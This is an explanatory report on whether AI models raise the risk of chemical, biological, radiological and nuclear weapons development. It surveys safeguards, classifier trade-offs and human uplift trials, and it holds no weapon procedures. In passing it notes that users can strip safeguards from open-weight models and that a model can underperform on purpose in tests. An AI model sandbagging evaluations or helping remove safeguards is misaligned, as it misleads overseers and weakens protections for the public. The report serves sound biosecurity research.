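# AI and dangerous technical knowledge about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: production, concealment and safeguards

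## What counts as dangerous technical knowledge, and where AI comes in

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons cause harm through poison, disease, radiation or a nuclear explosion. Building one takes technical knowledge, much of which is also used in medicine, farming, industry and power generation. Governments, AI developers and weapons specialists now want to know whether advanced AI models could give some of this knowledge to people who would otherwise lack it, and whether anyone would notice.

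Concern about AI is widespread and centres mostly on biology. In a 2026 Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). The experts were less worried about chemical attacks. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini expect AI to help defence too, by improving detection and crisis response, even as it helps states and other groups develop more sophisticated weapons (*AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, 2026).

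### Four kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon causes death or harm through the toxic properties of a chemical, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the OPCW, the international body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Regulated ingredients and difficult procedures both make an attack harder.

A biological weapon spreads disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants, according to UNODA's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Toxins are poisons from living things, and both the biological and chemical weapons treaties cover them. Skill is usually the main limit on making a biological weapon, because laboratories everywhere use the same equipment for legitimate work.

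A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material. Most would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or make them severely ill, but they could cause panic and a costly clean-up, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*. Obtaining the material is the hardest part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs*.

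A nuclear weapon draws its energy from reactions in atomic nuclei, and an attacker would need both scarce material and large industrial facilities.

These differences determine how much knowledge helps. Someone who cannot get the material for a nuclear weapon gains little from a better explanation of how one works. Where skill is the obstacle, anything that teaches skill could matter, which is largely why biology dominates the AI debate. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that analysts mistakenly apply a nuclear way of thinking to biology. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says they see that the equipment is on open sale and conclude that the weapons must be easy to make, without asking what the real barrier is.

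### Why no clean line exists

Dual-use knowledge serves legitimate science or industry but could also be used for weapons. The weapons treaties suggest why it is hard to separate out the dangerous part and restrict it, since neither treaty simply sorts substances into good and bad.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty permits industrial, agricultural, research, medical and other peaceful purposes, along with protection against chemical weapons, some military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 and now with 185 member states, likewise bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so under both treaties quantity is a check on the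 holder's stated purpose.

Knowledge can't be checked the way an inspector checks a factory, by comparing its stocks with its stated business. A textbook paragraph is the same for every reader, and someone who plans to misuse it doesn't need an unusual quantity.

The main alternative to judging purpose is to use lists, which can be both too narrow and too broad. In 2017 a US National Academies panel examined the country's policy on dual-use life sciences research, which focused on 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment. The panel found that this definition missed some security concerns, and Chemistry World reported that the rules could also needlessly hamper other work.

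AI companies now face the same difficulty, because the content of a request often doesn't reveal the user's intent. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which it had stopped people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved research that enhances dangerous viruses in order to understand them, a legitimate if contested branch of science. The company said that intent was hard to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives, and that safeguards would have to draw on evidence about the account and the institution behind it, as Bettelheim and Owens describe.

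The most useful working definition of "dangerous technical knowledge" is dual-use knowledge that would remove a real obstacle for someone trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Whether a fact does that depends on what the person already knows and what other obstacles they face, so the danger is a matter of degree.

### Four kinds of assistance

A model can do four different things with technical knowledge. To see how they differ, suppose someone is restoring an old motorcycle.

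The model might recall a published fact, such as a setting printed in the workshop manual. It might gather facts scattered across owners' forums, parts catalogues and old magazines. It might advise on a problem, suggesting likely causes and what to check next after the owner describes how the engine misfires. Or it might propose something new, such as a design for a replacement part that nobody has made before.

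An AI model adds least to what a library offers when it only recalls facts. When it gathers information, it saves the reader time and some judgement, because the reader no longer has to know which sources matter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that much weapons-relevant information is already on the internet, but a model lets a novice find it and put it in context faster. Advice differs even more from what a library offers, because a reader can't ask a book why their particular attempt failed. The Belfer Center at Harvard treats searching, reasoning and troubleshooting as the nearer-term concern and AI-assisted design as a longer-term one. Models can also propose designs, but Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated biological designs often fail to work as intended, so people must still test them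 in a laboratory.

A safeguard also has something different to act on in each of the four cases. A recalled fact comes from some document, which a developer could leave out of the training data. Gathered facts may be harmless individually and dangerous only in combination. Advice depends on how the user describes a problem, and a new proposal may not match anything already written down.

### Language models, biological models and agents

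The best-known AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are built on general language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and other material. Pretraining is the first and larger of two broad training stages. The model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model gains most of its knowledge of chemistry or biology at this stage, as a by-product of learning from text in general.

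Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of data. Developers use it to improve a model's performance in a subject and to train it how to respond to users, including when to refuse. Because fine-tuning comes after the initial training and costs far less, someone else can sometimes fine-tune the model again with a different aim.

That possibility depends on who holds the parameters. With a closed model, users send questions to the developer's computers and get answers back, and the developer can screen both. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them privately and alter them. This greatly benefits researchers and small companies, but the developer can't screen the questions or answers, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove many safeguards from these models.

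Specialised biological models learn from data such as protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, contrasts language models, which give technical guidance, with biological design tools, which design proteins and predict how genetic changes will affect an organism. A user learns little from a biological model alone, because its output is a structure or a sequence, and it takes training to ask for the right one and to judge the result. Few of these tools have safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that found them in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

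Agents blur the division between language models and specialised biological models. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or other models. A language model working as an agent can operate a specialised biological model for a user who could not have run it alone. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an early step in developing drugs. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reported that the company does not make such research abilities generally available in its most capable model. Some experts would prefer future biology to rely on single-purpose systems, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, because autonomy makes a system's behaviour harder to predict.

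### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the comparison resources, usually the internet alone. If 20 of 100 people complete a task with a search engine and 30 of 100 complete it with a model as well, the uplift is ten percentage points. The same result could also be reported as a 50% increase, so readers need the underlying numbers to interpret it. A model that only repeats what a search would have found in the same time gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

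Researchers mostly cannot measure AI uplift on real weapons tasks. Bengio and colleagues explain that running or publishing such a study might break national security law or weapons treaties. Researchers often use proxy tests instead, which replace dangerous knowledge with related but harmless material. They then also have to establish how well the harmless material represents the dangerous knowledge.

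The field's deepest disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a case from the Soviet weapons programme. An institute in Russia developed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not reproduce the weapon until scientists from the original site came to work beside them. The effort took five years, much of it spent adapting the process to the new site.

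Her explanation is that such knowledge is spread across individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals are unaware of some of what they know. Teams know more than any one member does, and lose that knowledge when they break up. Organisations hold some in their working habits. On this view, instructions from an AI model are one more document, and a beginner cannot tell when they are wrong.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), by contrast, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They say this creates a false sense of security, because language models can put into words many of the elements that make technical projects succeed. Recent opinion has moved some way towards their view. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that improving AI lowers the expertise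 needed for biological misuse.

The Soviet history is good evidence that documents alone were not enough, even for trained staff with state support. It is weaker evidence about an AI system that answers follow-up questions, because the plant in Kazakhstan had nobody to answer them until the visitors arrived. The dispute is over how much the visitors helped through conversation and how much through hands-on demonstration. Archives are unlikely to settle this, which is why trials with real people matter so much.

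### Three questions that people run together

In public debate about AI and weapons, people often conflate three questions: whether a model contains the knowledge, whether it will give that knowledge to a user who asks, and whether having the answer changes what the user can do.

A model's knowledge, its willingness to share it, and its effect on what people can do require different evidence. Developers test knowledge with benchmarks (standard sets of questions), preferably on a version of the model with its refusals removed. They test willingness by giving the finished product concerning requests and counting how many it answers. Only a comparison of people with and without the model gives direct evidence of what those people can do.

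Whether a model knows a fact, whether it will share it, and whether the answer helps the user are separate questions. A model may contain a fact but refuse to give it, or lack the fact but find it in seconds with a web browser. It may also answer fully and correctly without helping a user who lacks the necessary material or manual skill. So a high benchmark score, such as one model's result above 94% of experts on questions about virology laboratory problems, establishes that the model has knowledge but does not establish how much risk it poses. A high refusal rate applies only to the product that the testers examined. If the same model is available for download, a determined user may be able to remove its refusals.

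Developers have had to act before they had all three answers. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards, saying they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

### Where a safeguard can act

Safeguards can act at four points between knowledge and a weapon: the training data, the model, the conversation and the purchase of materials.

Developers can filter training data to remove dangerous documents before a model learns from them. This is the earliest safeguard available to developers, and it is especially attractive for open-weight models because users cannot reactivate knowledge the model never learned. However, filtering can also remove useful science, and an AI agent may be able to look up the missing information.

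Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have tried to remove or isolate particular knowledge after a model has learned it. If others can alter the model, the effectiveness of these measures depends on their tamper resistance, meaning how much work it takes to undo them.

During a conversation, the usual safeguard is a classifier, which sorts content into categories such as "concerning" and "benign". It can check the user's request, the model's reply or both. Dangerous content that it misses is a false negative, and harmless content that it flags is a false positive. Making the classifier stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and because dangerous requests are rare, the false positives can far outnumber the dangerous requests it catches. For example, a hypothetical service might have a million conversations a day, ten of them dangerous.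 If a classifier caught nine of those ten but wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless conversations, it would stop about a thousand harmless conversations a day, many of them probably from students, doctors and working scientists.

Materials are bought outside the AI system, so controls on them work the same way whether a buyer learned from an AI model, a library or a colleague. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. The OPCW points out that toxic chemicals have many legitimate uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to keep these chemicals from being diverted to weapons. Such controls depend on sellers checking orders and on governments requiring them to do so.

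Few specialists would rely on any one of these points. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology*, arrange the available measures by the steps an attacker would have to take, from accessing information to obtaining physical materials. A RAND report of August 2026 proposes nine measures along similar lines and adds detection and deterrence, treating public health preparedness as a deterrent in itself. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Guerra also wants tiered access to the most sensitive biological data, so that legitimate scientists can keep using it while others are shut out. Biologists have mostly published such data openly, and restricting it could slow the research it is meant to support.

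## Tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology

Researchers cannot watch people try to make biological weapons with and without a model, so they use three kinds of indirect test. They put exam-style questions to the model, ask people to write plans that experts mark, and have people do harmless laboratory work that calls on similar skills. Each kind of test gives more direct evidence than the one before, but is harder to carry out. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models refuse dangerous requests, describes trials with human participants as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Researchers now have plenty of evidence about what models know, much less about what people can plan with a model's help, and very little about what people can do in a laboratory.

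### Benchmarks

Researchers compare the share of benchmark questions that a model answers correctly with the share that human experts do. The best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, which asks about practical problems in virology. Each question lists several statements, and a respondent scores only by picking out all the true ones. Experts average about 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except an AI model or a colleague.

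Current models score far higher. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 on two longer automated planning tasks, above the 0.80 that the company treats as notable. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent beat the median expert on all three.

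Small differences between models mean little on these tests. Anthropic recently rebuilt its version of the virology test to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% and then 59%, so their ranking reversed although neither model had changed.

A larger problem is that a high score may not mean a model would help a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language, so the test measures how well a model answers someone who already knows what to ask. A novice may ask a vaguer question and fail to notice a wrong answer. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models outscore experts. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the publicly described benchmarks have all saturated quickly. Epoch AI adds that even benchmarks designed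 around practical laboratory skill leave out much of the complexity of real work. A low score isn't fully reassuring either, since a model can underperform in a test.

Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging biological risk. It plans to retire one of them because it doubts that passing answers would work biologically.

### How to read an uplift ratio

Trials with people need a different measure. The usual one is the uplift ratio:

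uplift ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, 2 means it doubled the success rate, and anything below 1 means people did worse with it. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 people succeeded with only a search engine and 30 of 100 with both a search engine and a model, the ratio is 1.5.

Luck also affects how many people succeed, so researchers report a range along with the ratio. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true ratio in about 95 of every 100 studies run the same way. With 100 people in each group and 20 and 30 successes, the interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.5. That range includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect, but also with the model more than doubling the success rate. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to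 about 1.3 to 1.75, and chance alone would no longer plausibly explain the difference.

An interval that includes 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model is harmless. If the interval is wide, the study was probably too small to tell.

The ratio also does not show the starting point. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% both give a ratio of 3, but one would worry a security official much more than the other.

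### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, tested how novices do on the benchmark questions when they can use AI. The study used eight sets of biology tasks, all done at a computer. One group could use the internet and several leading models from the first half of 2025, while the other could use only the internet.

Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy worked through written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison. Another 47 participants with technical backgrounds took on longer tasks that involved programming. Each worked under only one condition, usually on one task. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

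Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of success of those without it, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is well above 1, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. This figure is an odds ratio, not the uplift ratio defined above. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4, while the odds rose about fourfold, from roughly 0.05 to 0.21. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless use the words "more accurate" for the 4.16 figure, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the wording.

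Both figures are large, but the novices started from a very low score. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Random guessing on a question with four statements would be right about one time in 16, so the novices without AI did no better than guessing. With AI they passed the expert average of 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores.

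That comparison probably favors the novices, since the experts had a short time limit and no AI. It still matters for security, because someone planning misuse would have no time limit.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Participants checked answers, compared models and sometimes rejected a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that deferring more to the model was associated with better scores. The study therefore probably understates how much the models could have helped with computer-based tasks, and people with more experience using AI might have benefited more.

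The one exception to the pattern was a set of tasks in which both groups scored about the same (0.53 with AI and 0.58 without). The researchers suspect that giving everyone the key published paper at the start removed most of the advantage of having AI. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so this result is weak evidence.

Refusals seem to have made little difference elsewhere. According to Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI did not mention any difficulty with the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards of the time hardly hindered misuse. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes any participants whose questions never triggered a safeguard. The participants were also answering benchmark questions, which models may be less likely to refuse than requests from someone trying to make a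 weapon.

### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, people write a plan for a given scenario, with a time limit and a set of resources. Specialists then mark the plan for accuracy, completeness or its chance of working. Unlike a benchmark with separate questions, this tests whether people can combine many pieces of information sensibly. The exercise can't show whether anyone could carry out the plan. The marks also depend on the graders' judgement, and a plan can earn most of them despite one error that would make it fail.

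RAND and OpenAI ran early exercises of this kind in 2024, and neither found that AI gave a statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. The models they tested are long out of date.

More recent trials have found clear effects, including among experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans. Those with the model earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. No participant produced a complete plan. *Section 2* (2026), an outside summary of part of the card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures for participants with Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

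A trial's average mark can make participants look closer to success than the number of critical failures does. The average mark rose from 37% to 64%, while the average number of critical failures fell from about seven to about four. If a single critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, that reduction may not change the outcome, though it leaves fewer problems for a later model to remove.

For the September card on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biology specialists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also worked with Mythos 5 thought the new model was no better, and no expert has given any Claude model a 4. Anthropic mainly tested an earlier version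 of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed, which still refused occasionally.

Anthropic also ran a defensive planning task in which biologists with PhDs worked with people skilled at using AI. Two of the five teams had a specialist in the relevant field and three had a generalist. After 16 hours, the specialists' plans scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic takes this as a sign that generalists with AI can largely make up for missing specialist knowledge. With only five teams, the result is suggestive at most. There was also no team without AI, so it's hard to say how much the model contributed to the similarity between the groups.

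A larger exercise followed in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. The teams had 16 hours, or about two working days. Graders estimated that their work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Across the two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

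In those results, the tool saves a lot of time but still produces plans that experts don't expect to work. However, the time saved is a grader's estimate, and people are poor judges of how they would have done under conditions they never faced. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, considers the improvement modest but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

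Some planning exercises compare one model with another. The AI company Reflection tested whether releasing its Beam model would add to the help already available from a rival model, Kimi K3. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants had five hours for a planning task and didn't know which model they were using. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but the trial was too small for statistical significance, and one participant's result was far out of line with the rest. Participants could use only their assigned model, and no group used the internet alone, so the trial could suggest which model helps more but could not measure the uplift from either. Reflection says laboratory trials are under way.

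Developers' conclusions are harder to compare than their benchmark scores, because each company chooses its own exercises and decides what would count as alarming. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When OpenAI launched an agent in 2025, it applied its "High" biological safeguards as a precaution, while stating in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists CBRN information as one of the four areas of severe risk that the company's framework covers. Epoch AI complains that developers often reveal so little about their methods that outsiders can't tell what the tests measure. Some of that secrecy is sensible, since detailed criteria for grading a dangerous plan could themselves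 be dangerous.

### Novices in a laboratory

A laboratory trial comes closest to testing what people can do. Participants work with real equipment on harmless material, and researchers test what they produce. Such a trial can't show whether the same people could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or complete a real project from beginning to end.

By far the largest public test of this kind ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each of five laboratory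 tasks as often as they liked. Their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI.

The researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. The staff who judged the samples didn't know the group assignments either. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, which had a representative on the board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

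The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so this result alone is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The more widely quoted figure of about 1.4 comes from a later analysis. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that pooled information from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range. The range includes no effect, but they put the chance of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this method after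 seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The upper end of the range still suggests that AI's average effect on such tasks was not much larger than a factor of two and a half.

Participants with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers recorded progress at 22 points across the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of those points. The estimated probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. AI therefore probably had an effect, but it was too small or came too early in the work to change how many people finished within eight weeks.

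The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Outside experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. All four figures were far too high. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

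An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States suggests that AI was more helpful, but it had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave employees with no laboratory experience a three-day laboratory task. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

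That is an uplift ratio of 3, but it supports almost no conclusions. If the model had made no difference, chance alone would still have put at least three of the four successes in the AI group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. The results after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper gives a total of three successes for the group without AI but describes only two. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the pilot was too small for statistical significance. They argue that studies like theirs should focus on recording how people work with a model, since trials in real laboratories will rarely be large enough to measure the effect precisely.

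### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

These trials bear directly on the dispute over tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey consider it a weaker barrier than most safety assessments assume. Their evidence includes a historical case of someone who taught himself difficult technical work, and conversations with three models from 2024. They judged the models' guidance on a biological task to be accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon.

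However, nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory. The conversations are evidence that the models had relevant knowledge and could explain it, but like benchmarks, they are weaker evidence of whether AI helps people in practice. It is disputed whether a beginner could have acted on the explanation. When Hong and colleagues put beginners in a laboratory with newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey had used, 73 of 77 failed to complete the core sequence, so accurate answers were evidently not enough for most of them.

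Participants' opinions were consistent with these results. Those who had AI considered it less useful at the end of the trial than in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach some skills better than text does, as people who argue that tacit knowledge matters would expect.

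Still, the trial suggests that some novices can get far without a teacher. Five people completed the core sequence with only the internet, 156 hours of laboratory time and a supply of materials. More than half of the internet group, which had no AI, also succeeded at one task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

The trial also does not test the strongest version of the opposing view. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in her account of the Soviet programme, stresses knowledge held by teams and organisations, and the difficulty of making a process work in a new place. Hong and colleagues gave individuals separate tasks in an already equipped laboratory. A much higher success rate would have shown that individuals can learn bench skills from a model, but not whether a group could run a whole project.

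**Model age** is the most obvious reason not to apply these results to the present. The newest model that participants had for more than a brief period was GPT-5, which became available in the last weeks of the trial. Several generations of models have come out since. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Mythos Preview 57%, though scores have since levelled off at just under 60%. It is unknown how far such gains carry over to laboratory work, because the 2025 trial found so little connection between test scores and performance in the lab. It would be a mistake to treat the trial's upper limit of about 2.6 as a ceiling for current models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

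Both laboratory studies recruited novices, who may be the users least able to benefit. People with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may gain more. Similarly, Anthropic's specialists saw in September 2026 that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. However, a trained person already knows more and needs less help. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit on the one task they could check, but nearly all of their participants were beginners, so the check was weak.

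Practice with AI might also affect the results. Two fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and some barely used the models. But heavier users did no better on the task that Hong and colleagues examined, so low use probably doesn't explain the poor results there. Using a model well may be a separate skill that four hours of training didn't teach.

Refusals probably had a limited effect on the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers could not have blocked the participants' questions. A model can also refuse because of its training, but the tasks were harmless and participants sent an average of 23 requests a day. In RAND's 2024 study, by contrast, participants used ordinary public versions of the models and did encounter refusals, which may have hidden some uplift. A trial should keep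 safeguards on if its purpose is to measure the product that most people use, and off if its purpose is to measure what someone could get from a stolen model or an altered open-weight one.

On present evidence, Brent and McKelvey are right that specialists have sometimes overrated tacit knowledge, but their claim that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user to success goes well beyond what novices managed in 2025. For those models and users, there was a gap between knowing what to do and being able to do it. No public trial has yet tested whether that gap persists with current models or for people with laboratory experience.

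A better trial would need more people or easier tasks. If 6.6% of participants succeed without AI, as they did in Cambridge, a study needs roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many per group as Hong and colleagues had, and their trial already took eight weeks of laboratory time. Active Site, which ran the trial, planned a follow-up for later in 2026, but developers will probably have released newer models before the results appear.

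## Chemical, radiological and nuclear knowledge

Most trials of AI uplift concern biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biological weapons. The results of those nine may not apply to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, because the main obstacle differs from one kind of weapon to another.

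Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, point out that chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person involve different technical steps from a pandemic virus. They argue that pandemic risk is therefore a poor proxy for these other threats, and that each needs its own tests. Models may also be more capable in some of these subjects than in others, because biologists publish most of their work while governments keep much of nuclear weapons design secret. Test results in biology could therefore understate or overstate the risk elsewhere.

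### One test across four domains

In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, published a study that applied the same procedure to all four kinds of weapon. They tested an unnamed frontier model before its release. Researchers using their method, Threshold Exceedance Criteria, fix a set of conditions in advance and conclude that a model gives dangerous help only if all of them hold. AI companies' safety policies already refer to non-experts, expert-level instruction and material uplift, but each company defines these terms differently, so their findings are hard to compare.

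**The definition of a non-expert** depended on the domain. For chemical, biological and radiological planning, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a degree in the field. For nuclear planning, they could have taken no more than two courses in nuclear science, and none were required. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. The paper reports 527 participants, but its group sizes add up to 531.

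Gupta and colleagues left out complete beginners, who they thought could not act on a model's guidance, and trained people, who they assumed could already plan an attack without help. The second assumption is doubtful, because the Soviet plant had trouble with the anthrax weapon and Claude Mythos Preview helped biologists with PhDs. The study therefore addresses whether a model creates new threats among people with a little training, but does not show how much it would help those with more.

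As a baseline, participants without the model searched the open internet with a traditional search engine. If those with the model had no search engine, the study measured how well a model replaces one, so its results could understate what someone would achieve with both.

The researchers measured help in creating a plan separately from help in revising one. Someone who has no idea where to begin needs different help from someone with a weak draft. For creating, they compared plans that people wrote with the model from the start with plans that others wrote using only a search engine. For revising, they brought some of the search-engine participants back for a second day, gave them the model, and compared each person's new plan with the old one. In at least one domain, the two results moved in opposite directions, and both changes were statistically significant.

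However, some of any improvement measured after revision could come from the extra time rather than the model. Participants spent six hours on a first plan and another four revising it with the model, but nobody spent a second day revising with only a search engine.

Specialists then marked the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Some judged the science and others the practical side of carrying out an attack. Each plan received four to six assessments, with additional markers where the first ones disagreed strongly.

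To count as material, uplift had to pass two tests on at least one measure. The difference had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, since checking many measures will turn up some differences by chance. It also had to be at least a tenth of the measure's range, so a probability measured from 0 to 100% had to rise by at least ten percentage points. The stated rule required both tests to be met for creating a plan and for revising one.

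The estimated chance of success is how likely the specialists thought a plan made with the model was to deliver its weapon or, in the nuclear case, to obtain and move nuclear material. The reliability threshold comes from the record of past plots and thefts.

| Domain | Material uplift | Conversations rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of success | Reliability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
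| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Only the radiological domain showed confirmed material uplift. Biology, the domain that worries specialists most, showed the least sign of uplift. Testing this model on biology alone and assuming the other domains were similar would have missed the one result that led the developer to act.

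Good explanations from a model may do little to improve people's plans. Specialists judged 69% of the chemical conversations to be at least as good as teaching by an expert, the highest share in any domain, yet chemical plans did not improve meaningfully. Presumably, either the participants without the model found much of the same information with a search engine, or the model's explanations did not carry over into plans in a useful form. The trials in biology found a similar gap between what models could explain and what people could do.

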